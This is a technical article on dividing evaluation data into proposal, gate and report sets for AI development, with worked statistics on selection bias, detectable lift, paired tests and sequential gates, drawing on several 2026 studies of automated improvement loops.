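# Separating proposal, gate and report data in AI development, and returning only counts and hashes from the hidden sets

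## Why test examples need separate jobs

Developers who are improving an AI system test it repeatedly, usually on the same examples, and after enough rounds the score can depend more on those examples than on the quality of the system. One defence is to divide the examples into three sets with different jobs. Developers study the proposal set freely to find improvements, and use the hidden gate set to decide whether each change goes into the product. The report set stays closed until the end, when they use it to produce the figure they publish. In the strict form, the holder of the hidden examples doesn't tell the developers which ones failed, and sends back only totals, such as "445 of 500 passed", and hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file that change if anyone alters the file.

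### What a test score estimates

A labelled example is an input paired with the answer that someone has judged correct, such as an email marked "spam" or "not spam". For an AI agent that acts on other software, the label may instead be a check on the outcome. In one benchmark used in *Beyond Prompts* (Zhao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), an Airbnb study of such agents, a case passes when the agent's tool calls leave the software in the same final state as a stored reference.

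Machine learning developers have long sorted labelled examples into training, validation and test sets, and the EU's AI Act now defines all three. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, developers use training data to fit a system's learnable parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. They use validation data to evaluate the trained system and tune everything else about it. Testing data are used to evaluate the system independently before it goes on the market. "Held-out" is a looser term for examples kept out of some part of development, so a validation set is held out from training but not from tuning.

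A test set gives a fair estimate of performance when the system does not depend on the examples in it. Suppose a developer finishes a system, then tests it on 500 new examples drawn from the same stream of cases that it will meet in use. The share that pass is a fair estimate of the true pass rate over all such cases. It will be slightly off, but it has no tendency to be too high. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes this condition as independence, and explains that a confidence interval around the score is valid if nothing about the system depends on the held-out examples. The paper adds that developers rarely use a held-out set only once, and lists common habits that break independence, including tuning settings against the set, using it to decide when to stop training, and looking at the results before deciding what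 to try next.

Freedman's paradox, which Dwork and colleagues retell, shows that choosing variables and testing them on the same data can produce false findings. Freedman simulated data in which the explanatory variables had no relationship to the outcome. He kept the variables that happened to look significant and fitted a regression on those, and the relationships came out significant on the standard test. Each step is reasonable on its own, but the test assumes that the variables were chosen without looking at the data. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes the same problem in machine learning competitions, where entrants repeatedly use one held-out set.

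### Who may see what, and how often

Suppose a team wants to reduce the mistakes made by a filter that sorts requests into allowed and not allowed. It has 2,000 labelled requests and divides them into 800 proposal, 500 gate and 700 report examples. An example passes when the filter's decision matches the label. With the current filter, the baseline, 430 of the 500 gate examples pass, or 86.0%.

The proposer is the person, team or AI agent that devises the changes. The proposer may read all 800 proposal examples, sort the failures by type, train on the examples, paste them into a prompt and rerun them every hour.

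An evaluator, which may be a person or a program, holds the 500 gate examples. The proposer submits each fixed new version it wants to try (a candidate), and the evaluator runs it on those examples and returns an aggregate count. Each submission is one query. The proposer can use the count to calculate the lift, which is the candidate's pass rate minus the baseline's on the same examples, in percentage points. A candidate that passes 445 has a lift of 3.0. The evaluator does not reveal which 55 requests failed or quote any of them. The team reuses these 500 examples for every candidate, perhaps dozens of times.

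The team fixes every choice before anyone runs anything on the 700 report examples. The evaluator then runs the final version and the baseline on them once, and the team publishes the results. *SPLICE* (2026), which describes a method for automatically improving prompts, provides the justification. Its finished prompt depends only on the training examples, the validation examples and the optimizer's randomness, so it is independent of the test sample, and the reported number needs no correction for how many alternatives the search tried. This no longer holds if the team dislikes the published figure, changes the filter and runs the 700 examples again, because the team is then using them as gate examples.

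Published papers use different names for these roles. Zhao and colleagues call them repair, gate and scorecard, and use 100, 100 and 600 cases for them on one benchmark. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which studies AI graders of clinical notes, uses an "accept" split to pick the winning version and a separate held-out test. The component that proposes changes never sees the accept split. *Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes an automated loop that repairs an agent's failures on questions about long chat histories, with splits named OPTIMIZE and CONFIRM. In *VeRO* (2026), where AI agents improve other AI agents, one benchmark has only an optimization split and a test split.

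| Work | Proposal role | Gate role | Report role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | repair | gate | scorecard |
| *SPLICE* | training | validation | test |
| Nakajima | OPTIMIZE | CONFIRM | CONFIRM again |
| *VeRO*, one benchmark | optimization | optimization again | test |

A set's name is a poor guide to its job. If developers read the failures in a "validation set" one by one, it is a proposal set.

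The lower two rows of the table each give one set two jobs, which causes a different problem in each case. In Nakajima's most successful run, four repairs in turn passed the same 100 CONFIRM questions, and the published ten-point gain was measured on those questions too. Nakajima concedes that such reuse can inflate the rate of false positives. The selection pressure was probably mild, since across five runs only 16 of 44 candidates reached CONFIRM and only two of those failed there, but the published gain is still a gate score used as a report score. *VeRO* has a sound published score, because it comes from 100 examples that the search did not touch. Its choice of version is less reliable, because the agents picked the version that did best on the 98 examples they had been working on. The paper acknowledges this risk and accepts it rather than split the 98 further.

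### The luckiest of twenty candidates

Suppose the proposer submits 20 candidates for the filter and none is any better than the baseline. Each has a true pass rate of exactly 86%, and their mistakes are unrelated to one another. Their scores will still differ, because 500 requests are only a sample. The standard deviation of a pass rate p measured on n examples is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.86 \times 0.14}{500}} \approx 0.0155,$$

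or about 1.55 points, roughly eight requests. A single candidate's score will therefore land within about three points of the truth 95% of the time. The team, however, looks at the best of 20. A University of Washington table of normal order statistics puts the expected maximum of 20 independent draws at 1.867 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying by 1.55 gives 2.9 points. On average, then, the winner passes 444 or 445 of the 500 gate examples and looks like an 89% filter. On the 700 report examples it can expect 602 passes, which is 86% again.

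This is selection bias, and it occurs even if nobody cheats or reads a hidden request. On average, the higher-scoring of two equally good candidates looks 0.9 points too good, the best of five looks 1.8 points too good, and the best of 39 only 3.3. Shrinking the gate set increases the bias more than adding candidates does. With 50 gate examples instead of 500, the best of 20 would look about nine points better than it is.

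The inflated score also distorts the next comparison. If the team releases the winner, later candidates have to beat its 445 passes on the same 500 requests. A candidate with a true pass rate of 88% would pass 440 on average, so it would look one point worse than the released version even though it is two points better.

When candidates do differ, the highest scorer is usually still the best choice, but its score is a bad estimate of how good it is. *Available Guardrails* (2026), on systems that answer only when they are reliable enough, addresses this problem when choosing among eight ways of partitioning its data. If the same data were used to construct and compare the options, the noise that shaped them would also determine which one looked best. The paper's remedy is to construct the options on one subset, select on another and certify the result on data used in neither step. It also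 notes that every split leaves fewer examples for each job, so separate selection helps only if it removes more bias than the smaller samples add in noise. For the filter team, splitting the data means that developers may not study 1,200 labelled requests, 60% of the total.

The 2.9 points are close to a worst case for 20 equal candidates, because real candidates are seldom independent. Most are the baseline with a few lines changed, and they get the same requests wrong. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured this similarity in 66 image classifiers built for the ImageNet benchmark. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, against 62% if their errors had been independent. Chance tends to raise or lower the scores of similar candidates together, so the winner's lead from luck is smaller. If every pair among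 the 20 filters gave the same result on 95% of requests, the winner's expected excess would fall from 2.9 points to about 1.3. (Two unrelated 86% filters would disagree on 24% of requests, so the excess is multiplied by the square root of 5/24.) A proposer that rewrites the filter from scratch each time loses some of that protection.

### Routes to overfitting

A system overfits a set of examples when its score on them rises without a matching rise on new cases. This can happen through picking the luckiest score, training on the examples, or designing changes after reading particular failures. The protocol needs a different part to address each cause.

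The crudest route is to train on the gate examples. A filter that stored the 500 gate requests with their labels would score 100% on them and be useless on new requests. Pasting gate examples into the filter's prompt as demonstrations has the same effect on a smaller scale. The evaluator prevents both by withholding the gate text and labels from the proposer, which has only the 800 proposal examples to train on.

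Developers can overfit to test examples without training on them, because reading failures and fixing them feels like ordinary good engineering. Suppose a developer sees that the filter blocked a question about how to kill a frozen process on a laptop, and adds a line that allows "kill" near computing words. The line may improve the filter, or it may fix three requests in the set and break as many elsewhere. The developer can't tell which by testing on the requests that prompted the line, because it was written to pass them. The baseline fails 70 gate examples, each worth 0.2 points, so someone who read all 70 could write fixes that gain 14 points on the gate set without improving results on new requests.

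The proposal set is where developers can do this kind of reading without harm, and the counts-only reply stops them doing it on the gate set. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes the same rule for a group of AI agents that improve another agent. The controlling program extracts a single pass rate from the held-out cases and never puts their inputs, expected answers or failures in the agents' prompts. The pass rate serves only as a warning of overfitting, and often a weak one, since most of the held-out sets contain four to eight cases. The paper's best evidence is a gain of 10.5 points on held-out cases, alongside 11.1 on the cases the agents could see, but there were only 19 held-out cases, so the 10.5 points represent a net change of two cases.

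In one early run of Nakajima's loop, the score rose by 18 points, or nine questions, on the 50 questions the loop had studied, but by only four points on the 100 held-out questions. Chance and selection presumably explain part of the gap, and four points is at the edge of the run-to-run noise that Nakajima estimates, so these results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

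Hiding the gate examples does not stop a team from picking the best of 20 scores, because the team needs only the counts to do that. The report set keeps this selection from inflating the published figure, because the winner is scored on 700 requests that played no part in choosing it. Selection can still distort release decisions, but the team can limit the damage by submitting fewer candidates, requiring a larger lift, or bringing in new gate examples. *RubricWorld* (2026), which improves the scoring rubrics of AI graders, uses new examples each round. It divides its certification data in advance into a separate subset for each round, so that one round's outcome cannot reveal examples that a later round will use. If the filter team split its 500 gate examples across 20 rounds, each round would have 25, and the standard deviation of each score would rise from 1.55 points to about seven.

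Most teams will instead reuse the gate set and let each count influence what they submit next. Dwork and colleagues call this reuse adaptive. It can slowly fit a candidate to examples that the proposer has never read, since even a total reveals a little about them. However, the replication studies that Mania and colleagues cite found little overfitting on popular image benchmarks after years of such reuse.

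## Dividing examples into proposal, gate and report sets

Most of the work in making a good split comes before and after the random draw of 800, 500 and 700 requests, which takes one line of code. The filter team first defines the population its result should apply to and removes duplicates. It then chooses the unit to split on, stratifies, draws the split, checks it and freezes it.

### Population and duplicates

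The population is the range of cases that the published figure describes. "Requests to our filter" is too vague because it doesn't specify whether the figure covers next month's requests, new customers, or a language that makes up 1% of traffic. "English requests from paying customers over the next quarter" is specific enough to settle most of the later choices. The team should also ask who has already read the examples. Splitting a pool doesn't undo what developers have learned from it, so a pool they have worked on for months belongs in the proposal set, and the hidden examples have to come from elsewhere.

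Duplicates matter because a request that appears in both the proposal set and the gate set gives a candidate credit for remembering it. *Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pooled public collections of malicious "skills", which are installable packages of instructions for AI agents. The 8,414 malicious records contained 7,562 distinct texts, or 7,539 after ignoring differences in formatting. The researchers then excluded 34 of these because they also appeared elsewhere with the label "benign". Removing duplicates changes the population a little. If one request arrives fifty times a day but appears only once in the set, the set describes distinct requests rather than traffic. The team should either state that the published figure covers distinct requests or weight each request by how often it arrives.

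Near-duplicates are harder to find. A common measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a pair that this measure misses. Bayizere was trying to build a classifier to sort patients' messages in Kinyarwanda, a language of Rwanda, by urgency. The data included two ways of reporting a fever with a rash, one in the patient's voice and one in a relative's. The two share four of their ten distinct words, a similarity of 0.40, which is well below the project's near-duplicate threshold of 0.85. A threshold low enough to catch this pair would probably also merge messages about different illnesses. Bayizere relied instead on the authoring record, which listed both sentences under one concept. Such records (customer, template, source document, author) are worth keeping from the day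 of collection, because the text alone may not be enough to reconstruct them.

### The unit to split on

Examples that share an origin, such as paraphrases of one seed sentence, tasks from one code repository or messages from one customer, should stay in the same set. They resemble each other, so if they are split between the visible set and the hidden sets, the hidden sets partly repeat the visible one.

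KinyaMed is an extreme case. Its generator added different greetings, time expressions and closing lines to each authored sentence, and produced 446 rows from one sentence about fever and a rash. All 446 have the same label, since the additions do not change how urgent the message is. The evaluation set had 17,942 rows but only nine distinct authored sentences. Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of 86% and gets every version of a sentence right or every version wrong. The standard deviation of its score is then about 12 points. The usual formula gives 0.26 points because it treats the 17,942 rows as independent. Four of the nine sentences described critical cases, so misreading one of them would lower the share of critical cases the classifier catches by about 25 points.

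By contrast, an earlier KinyaMed split looked clean even though every one of its 114,321 evaluation rows contained a phrase that also appeared in training. The pipeline had recorded this, but the two overlap figures that people read, for identical texts and for shared families of phrases, were both zero.

How much the choice of unit changes a score depends on the data. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of text classifier under three splits of their 9,740 skills and measured macro-F1, which combines misses and false alarms into one score per class and averages the classes. Macro-F1 was 0.932 on a random split and 0.916 when they kept malicious skills with similar structure together. On skills from sources the classifier had never seen, it was 0.665, and the classifier flagged 62.4% of the benign skills as malicious, up from 9.4%. Leakage doesn't explain all of that drop, because the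 held-out sources also differ in how people built and labelled them, but 0.665 is still the relevant score for a team that has to handle skills from new sources.

The right unit for dividing examples therefore depends on the population the result is meant to cover. In *PluginRSI*, Shi, Miao and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent improve the software around a language model and tested the results on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 software-repair tasks. They used the same 400 tasks for proposal and gate, and kept the other 100 for the report. The same repositories appear in both groups, and Django supplies 45% of the 400 tasks and half of the 100. With one of the two models they used for the search, the method beat its best competitor by 4 points on the visible tasks and by 10 on the hidden ones. This is a reasonable test for a team that will keep working on those repositories but,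 as the paper acknowledges, it does not measure transfer to new ones.

Shi and colleagues held out whole subjects in the question-answering experiment, and there the lead shrank from 6.7 points to 2.0, which is five questions out of 250. The two experiments differ in more than the split, so the contrast is only suggestive.

### Stratifying and drawing

Stratifying means drawing separately within each category that matters, so that every set gets its share of each. If 300 of the 2,000 requests should be blocked, a plain random draw of 500 contains 75 of them on average but could easily contain 62 or 88. A stratified draw contains exactly 75. When whole groups have to stay together, the match is only approximate. A practical method is to place the largest groups first and use the small ones to even out the proportions.

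Stratifying can't help with a category that has very few groups. In the *PluginRSI* split, the only task from the Flask repository and both tasks from Seaborn fell in the visible set, so the hidden score doesn't measure performance on either repository. KinyaMed's evaluation set had only one sentence for routine cases, so a perfect score in that category meant the classifier got one sentence right.

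The team also has to choose between splitting the examples at random and splitting them by date. A random split mixes old and new requests in every set, so the score measures performance on the period when the team collected them. A split by date puts the oldest requests in the proposal set, later ones in the gate set and the latest in the report set. This is closer to use after release, when the filter receives requests with topics and phrasings that did not exist during development.

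With a dated split, the team can't directly compare scores on different sets. If a candidate passes 89% of the gate examples and 85% of the report examples, the team may have overfitted the gate, or the traffic may have changed. Running the baseline on both sets helps to distinguish these explanations, because harder traffic would normally lower the baseline's score too.

A sensible compromise for many teams is to draw the proposal and gate sets at random from older requests and reserve the newest for the report. A customer who was active throughout will have requests on both sides. The team can drop that customer's requests from one side, or accept that the reported figure covers only existing customers. Wang and colleagues had the same problem and removed the eight skills that came from both held-out and other sources.

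### Checking and freezing

The evaluator should run the checks, because some involve reading hidden text. The first is that no group appears in two sets. A program can then find the closest proposal example for each hidden one, and the evaluator can read the fifty closest pairs, whatever their similarity scores. The evaluator can also compare the baseline's pass rates on the proposal and gate sets, but should leave out the report set. For the filter, the difference between the two rates has a standard deviation of about two points, so a gap of six would suggest a faulty draw.

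A process should stop when it can't complete one of its checks. Bayizere's splitting program halts if the concept record lists a sentence that isn't in the inventory. If it continued, related sentences could end up in different sets without warning.

To freeze the split, the evaluator stores a manifest, a file listing the exact examples in each set along with the grader, settings and versions. Nobody redraws the split after that, because a team that redraws when a promising candidate fails is choosing a split that favors the candidate. Using a set for a new purpose can also make it unfit for its original one. Shi and colleagues later ran their search directly on the 100 hidden tasks to test whether components from the first search would speed up a second one. That experiment is legitimate, but those tasks can't serve as a report set for anything that comes out of it.

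### Examples that the model has already seen

A split controls which examples developers see, but the underlying language model may already have been trained on any of them during pretraining, when it learned from huge amounts of text. This risk is greatest with public benchmarks.

Developers can check whether a model remembers old examples by collecting new ones with the same procedure and comparing its pass rates on the two sets. A clearly lower pass rate on the new examples suggests that the model remembers the old ones, although the new ones may just be harder. The comparison also needs a lot of data, because the two sets contain different examples. With 200 old and 200 new examples and a pass rate near 86%, it reliably detects only gaps of about 10 points or more.

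Another test gives the model the first half of an example and checks whether it reproduces the rest word for word. Success on a long, unpredictable text is strong evidence of exposure, but failure is weak evidence against it, because a model can learn the answer to a question without being able to reproduce the question. The evaluator should run either test only where the model's provider doesn't train on the inputs, because otherwise the test will leak the examples.

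Prior exposure to the test examples distorts a pass rate more than it distorts the lift over a baseline. If the baseline and the candidate use the same underlying model, both benefit from any examples it memorized, although those examples leave less room for improvement. For the same reason, *PluginRSI*'s lead over its competitors, which used the same models, is more trustworthy than its 65% success rate on hidden tasks. This protection disappears when the candidate switches to a newer model, because the newer model's training data may include examples that the old one's did not. Private requests made after the model's training cutoff are the safest choice, which is another reason to keep the newest ones for the report set.

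### How large the gate has to be

The team needs to choose the size of each set before drawing any examples. Suppose the gate set has 500 requests, and a candidate passes 35 that the baseline failed but fails 20 that the baseline passed. The pass rate rises by 15 out of 500, or 3.0 percentage points, but only the 55 requests (11%) whose outcome changed give any information about which version is better.

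Let d be the share of examples that change outcome and n the number of examples. Each example adds 1, 0 or −1 to the difference between the versions, so the variance of the lift is approximately d/n. The smallest lift that the gate can reliably detect is

$$\text{minimum detectable lift} \approx (1.960 + 0.842)\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

The 1.960 comes from the two-sided 5% level, at which a measured lift counts as significant if it is at least 1.960 standard deviations from zero. A true lift of that size would fail to reach significance half the time, because the measured lift is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. If the true lift is another 0.842 standard deviations larger, the chance of detecting it, known as the power, rises to 80%. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), which audits methods for answering questions about long videos, uses the same calculation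 and points out that smaller effects can still be detected, though they are missed more often than found. The filter's gate would detect a true lift of 3.0 points about half the time.

| Gate examples | 5% change outcome | 11% change outcome | 25% change outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | out of reach | 9.3 points | 14.0 points |
| 500 | 2.8 points | 4.2 points | 6.3 points |
| 2,000 | 1.4 points | 2.1 points | 3.1 points |

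The formula gives 6.3 points for the top left cell, but a lift that large is impossible there because a lift can't exceed the share of examples that changed. A team can estimate that share before drawing the gate set by comparing two versions on examples it has already read. Halving the detectable lift takes four times as many examples, so going from 4.2 points to 3.0 takes about 960 examples instead of 500.

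A stricter significance level also requires more data. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark for routing requests in twelve languages, uses the 1% level, which raises the multiplier from 2.80 to 3.42. Its top five fine-tuned systems disagree on an average of 3.6% of its 322 items, or about twelve items. The paper calculates that a gap would have to reach 3.6 points to be detectable, so one system would have to win practically every disagreement. The largest gap between any two of the five was 2.8 points. The detectable difference also varies widely between tasks. *MedHELM* (2025) calculated it for 12 medical benchmarks, averaging over pairs of nine models, and got values from 0.008 to 0.087.

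All of this assumes that the examples are independent. If they come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of examples is n divided by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For example, if the 500 gate requests came from 100 customers with five each, and ρ were 0.3, they would be equivalent to about 227 independent requests, and the smallest detectable lift would rise from 4.2 points to 6.2. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) ran 36 coding tasks 13 times each and found design effects between 2.4 and 12.4, so its 468 paired results per model were equivalent to between 38 and 195 independent ones.

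Repeated runs help when a system's answers vary from run to run. In a worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), going from one run per question to ten cut the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. The extra runs average out the system's randomness but add no new questions, and they don't help with a filter that always gives the same answer.

Developers can't study the requests in the gate set, and the report can't use them. At an 86% pass rate, the filter's 800 proposal requests contain about 112 failures to learn from, and its 700 report requests give a published pass rate accurate to about 2.6 points either way. A gate of 960 would need 460 more requests. Taking them all from the proposal set would leave about 48 failures to study, while taking them all from the report set would widen the published margin to 4.4 points. A product team has good reason to prefer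 taking them from the report set, because the gate is used to accept or reject every candidate and the report describes only one. The Airbnb study's split of 100, 100 and 600 favors the report set instead.

### When there are too few examples

A very small gate can't confirm any realistic lift. If five examples change outcome, chance alone would make all five change in the same direction 6.25% of the time. With six examples, this falls to about 3%. To pass at the 5% level, a candidate therefore has to fix at least six examples even if it breaks none, which means a lift of 30 points on 20 examples or 12 on 50. Passing reliably takes a larger lift. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, plans one comparison with 50 pairs of questions. If 15 pairs differ, they have to split about 84% to 16% for 80% power, a difference of roughly 20 points.

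*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) comes from a vendor of agent-testing software, which scores each agent configuration on 25 conversational turns and then tests it on ten hidden turns with different traps. The separation is sound, but the hidden set is too small to catch errors reliably. An agent that made a release-blocking error on 7% of turns would get through all ten without one nearly half the time.

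Cross-validation makes better use of a small pool. The evaluator divides the groups into, for example, five parts, and the proposer develops a candidate on four and tests it on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been hidden once. This works for an automated proposer that starts afresh every time, but not for people, who remember what they read in the previous round. The combined score is an average over five different candidates, so it measures the method of making improvements rather than any one candidate. Cross-validation also leaves no untouched set for the report.

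Collecting new examples is usually better, and the old ones can then all go into the proposal set. Bayizere calculated that it takes 710 distinct sentences to show that accuracy is above 82% when the true figure is 86%. Writing them would take 24 to 36 hours at the paper's assumed rate of two to three minutes per sentence, which is a lot for a volunteer but not for most companies.

If a team can't get new examples, it should say that it has no gate. KinyaMed's release program counts distinct sentences, and because it had only nine, it returned no result for 38 combinations of language and urgency. A team in that position can still read every failure and have experts review each change, but it shouldn't present the score on those examples as a held-out result.

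## Deciding whether a candidate passes the gate

The team writes down the pass rule before the candidate arrives, because a team that picks its rule after seeing the counts can usually find one that the candidate passes. The rule specifies the comparison, the threshold, the number of runs and what happens if a run breaks down. The evaluator then freezes the candidate, runs it and the baseline on the same 500 gate requests, and counts how many requests the change fixed and how many it broke. Finally, the evaluator applies the rule and records the outcome, even if the candidate is rejected.

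*The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) describes an evaluator of this kind. The project repeatedly trained a small language model to predict what short programs print. After each round, a separate examiner program loads the new version from its files, so nobody has to trust a score from the training side. The examiner discards exam questions that also appear in the training data, runs the new version and its predecessor on the rest, applies a test that Schröder registered beforehand, and returns only totals.

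### Counting fixed and broken examples

The filter's candidate passes 445 of the 500 gate requests and the baseline passes 430. The evaluator groups the requests by outcome.

| | Candidate passes | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline passes | 410 | 20 |
| Baseline fails | 35 | 35 |

The candidate fixed 35 requests and broke 20. With f examples fixed, b broken and n in total, the standard deviation of its 3.0-point lift is

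$$\frac{\sqrt{f+b-(f-b)^2/n}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{55-0.45}}{500} \approx 0.0148.$$

The 95% interval, 1.96 standard deviations either way, is 0.1 to 5.9 points. If the two versions had run on different sets of 500 requests, the interval would have been −1.1 to 7.1 points. Using the same requests narrows it because the 445 requests with unchanged outcomes add no noise.

McNemar's exact test uses only the 55 requests whose outcome changed. If the two versions were equally good, each change would be as likely to be a fix as a break, and a split of 35–20 or more uneven, in either direction, would occur 5.8% of the time. The candidate therefore fails the exact test at the usual 5% level, although its interval lies just above zero.

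The two methods narrowly disagree because requests come in whole numbers. A split of 36–19 would have given a p-value of 3.0%, and no split of 55 gives a value between 3.0% and 5.8%. The exact test at the 5% level is therefore a test at the 3.0% level here, while the interval relies on a smooth curve with no such gaps. A common compromise, the mid-p value, counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 4.4%. A different result on one request would have removed the disagreement, so the team shouldn't read much into it, but it should name its test in advance.

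The strength of the evidence depends on how many requests the candidate fixed and how many it broke, not just on the totals. A candidate that fixed 20 requests and broke 5 would also pass 445 in total, with a p-value of 0.4%. The evaluator therefore has to keep the per-example results, even though the proposer never receives them.

Either calculation can be unreliable when examples are related. In one of Schröder's comparisons, the new version correctly answered 93 exam questions that the old version had missed, and missed 39 that the old version had answered correctly. The one-sided p-value was 0.0000015. However, the 889 questions came from only 25 templates, and an interval for the difference that allowed for this included zero.

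### Comparing decision rules

How strict the rule should be depends on what the team loses by accepting a useless change or rejecting a good one. The table gives the approximate chance that each of four rules accepts a candidate on the filter's gate, assuming 11% of outcomes change.

| Rule for accepting | Candidate truly equal | Truly 3 points better | Truly 3 points worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| More passes than the baseline | 47% | 98% | 1.8% |
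| At least 2 points more | 10% | 77% | under 0.1% |
| Better on the exact test at 5% | 2% | 48% | under 0.1% |
| 95% interval excludes a loss of 3 points | 53% | 98% | 2.5% |

The filter's candidate passes every rule except the exact test. Accepting any improvement lets through nearly half of the changes that do nothing, which may be tolerable for a one-line edit but not for a change that adds cost or complexity. A fixed margin, which the Ladder method for leaderboards also uses, is a reasonable compromise, but it has to suit the size of the gate. On 100 requests instead of 500, a candidate only as good as the current version would clear a 2-point margin about a third of the time.

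The last rule suits changes that the team wants for another reason, such as a switch to a cheaper model. A looser form of this rule accepts a candidate unless its measured score is more than 3 points below the baseline's. It would accept about 77% of candidates that are truly 2 points worse. Each accepted candidate becomes the next baseline, so these losses can add up. Running a fixed early version alongside the current baseline would reveal the decline.

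In *AGO AI Quality Gate*, Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026) use the looser rule as the "naive gate" in a simulation. A consulting firm uses the AGO software to decide whether clients can release new versions of systems that answer questions from documents. AGO uses both versions' results to calculate the probability that the candidate's true pass rate is more than 3 points below the baseline's. It blocks the candidate if that probability is at least 0.8, sends it to a person for review if the probability is below 0.8 but above a lower threshold, and otherwise promotes it.

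The simulation compared candidates with baselines on 20 to 200 examples, with 1,000 repetitions for each size. When the candidates were truly 5 points worse, the naive gate promoted 29.3% to 41.8% of them, while AGO promoted 22.2% to 35.1%. But AGO also blocked 23.8% to 48.6% of unchanged candidates or sent them to review.

AGO's advantage came from setting the review threshold at 0.40. With the default of 0.50, it promoted 29.8% to 43.9% of the worse candidates, which is no better than the naive gate. At 0.50, the Bayesian calculation mostly reproduces the naive rule, because the probability of a loss beyond 3 points exceeds one half only when the measured loss is about 3 points or more.

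AGO also treats the two versions' results as independent even when they come from the same examples. The added uncertainty pulls every probability toward one half, so clear regressions also become harder to block, although Zeloni and colleagues call the assumption conservative. Pairing the results by example would help at least as much as the Bayesian calculation does. With 200 paired examples and outcomes that differ between versions on 11% of them, even the naive gate would promote only about a fifth of the candidates that are 5 points worse.

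### Testing repeatedly

An ordinary significance test assumes that the evaluator looks at the result once, at the end. If the evaluator instead tests after every 50 requests and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 5%, a candidate no different from the baseline will produce a false alarm about 19% of the time.

A sequential test allows the evaluator to stop at any point. One way to build it is as a series of bets that the candidate is better. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1 + η for each fixed example and by 1 − η for each broken one, choosing the fraction η before seeing the outcome. If the candidate is no better than the baseline, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. For the filter, the best constant fraction in hindsight is about 0.27, and the final stake is

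$$1.27^{35} \times 0.73^{20} \approx 7.9.$$

That is well below 20, so the candidate that almost passed the exact test is far from passing this one. Because this test allows the evaluator to stop early, it provides weaker evidence from the same data.

Testing many candidates raises the same problem. If 20 candidates are no better than the baseline and each has a 2% chance of passing the exact test, the chance that at least one passes is about one in three. The standard correction divides the 5% level by 20. With 55 changed outcomes, a candidate would then need a split of 40–15 instead of 36–19. This raises the required lift from 3.4 points to 5.0, and few real improvements are that large.

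The TRUST gate in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) limits the expected share of accepted changes that are harmful, which is a weaker guarantee than limiting the chance of accepting even one. It uses a sequential test and divides an error budget among the rounds. Accepting a candidate makes the threshold easier to meet for later ones. A language model reads the history and assigns more of the budget to candidates that look promising, but the proof doesn't require its judgments to be correct.

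The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. In the experiments, the budget allowed 30% of accepted changes to be harmful, and a change counted as harmful only if it caused a true loss of at least 10 points, so a series of 9-point losses would not violate the guarantee. The proof also assumes that reusing validation examples inflates a harmful candidate's score by no more than a set amount, effectively 2 points in these experiments. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how to determine the right limit from data.

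TRUST did much better in practice than the guarantee requires. Gao and colleagues tested it on three benchmarks with two models, running 30 rounds of changes on 200 validation examples and measuring the results on 300 others. When a simple gate accepted any change that raised the validation score, 45.6% of the accepted changes were not improvements, compared with 2.8% for TRUST. The final systems differed far less, with an average gain of 24.8 points for TRUST and 23.6 for the simple gate, which finished ahead in two of the six settings. The simple gate had accepted many useless changes, but it had also accepted many more of the good ones than TRUST did.

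Stricter gates did worse. Two of them limited the chance of any false acceptance across all rounds; one accepted nothing, and the other accepted three changes in total across its runs. PACE, which runs a sequential test on each candidate without a shared budget, gained 22.4 points on average. Gao and colleagues also cite RSEA, which takes the more basic precaution of keeping its proposal and gate examples separate.

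Nakajima's loop took that precaution but made no correction for reusing its CONFIRM questions. It accepted any candidate that didn't score lower on them, although Nakajima estimates the noise between runs at 2 to 4 points. In the weakest run, it promoted six changes. Five were prompt repairs, with measured gains of 1, 7, 9, 0 and 1 points. The repair with no gain had fixed five questions and broken five. The run began at 78% and ended at 79%.

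Nakajima describes each figure as a gain over the version just before it and explains that later repairs reworked the same questions. But the last repair's counts (seven fixed, six broken) are identical to those for the whole run, and the same is true of the most successful run. The loop may therefore have compared at least some repairs with the original version. If so, it accepted a drop from 9 points above the original to level with it. An evaluator can rule this out by recording the baseline version for every count.

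### Results that vary between runs

Unlike the filter, many AI systems give different results from run to run, and Nakajima's model did so even on its most predictable setting. The evaluator can measure this variation by running the baseline twice on the gate set and counting the outcomes that change. Schröder's examiner ran this check and found no changes on 889 questions, so any later difference between versions came from the models themselves.

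If the baseline's results on the same example often change between runs, the evaluator should run both versions several times and compare their average results on each example. The team has to set the number of runs in advance, because rerunning a candidate until it passes also selects for luck. The evaluator should rerun the baseline too, because a stored score from a lucky run makes the gate too hard to pass, and a provider may have changed the underlying model since.

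Training adds a different kind of randomness. Schröder retrained four models on exactly the same data with different random seeds. On a fresh exam of 2,340 questions, one retrained model gained 87 and lost 57 compared with its original, a difference that passed the paired test with a one-sided p-value of 0.8%. The other three gained 70 and lost 56, gained 48 and lost 56, and gained 35 and lost 55. The first result is reasonable evidence that one particular set of parameters is better, and a team that releases exactly those parameters can rely on it. It is not evidence that the training method is better, because the method was the same. If the team retrains before release, the retrained version is a new candidate.

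### Several checks at once

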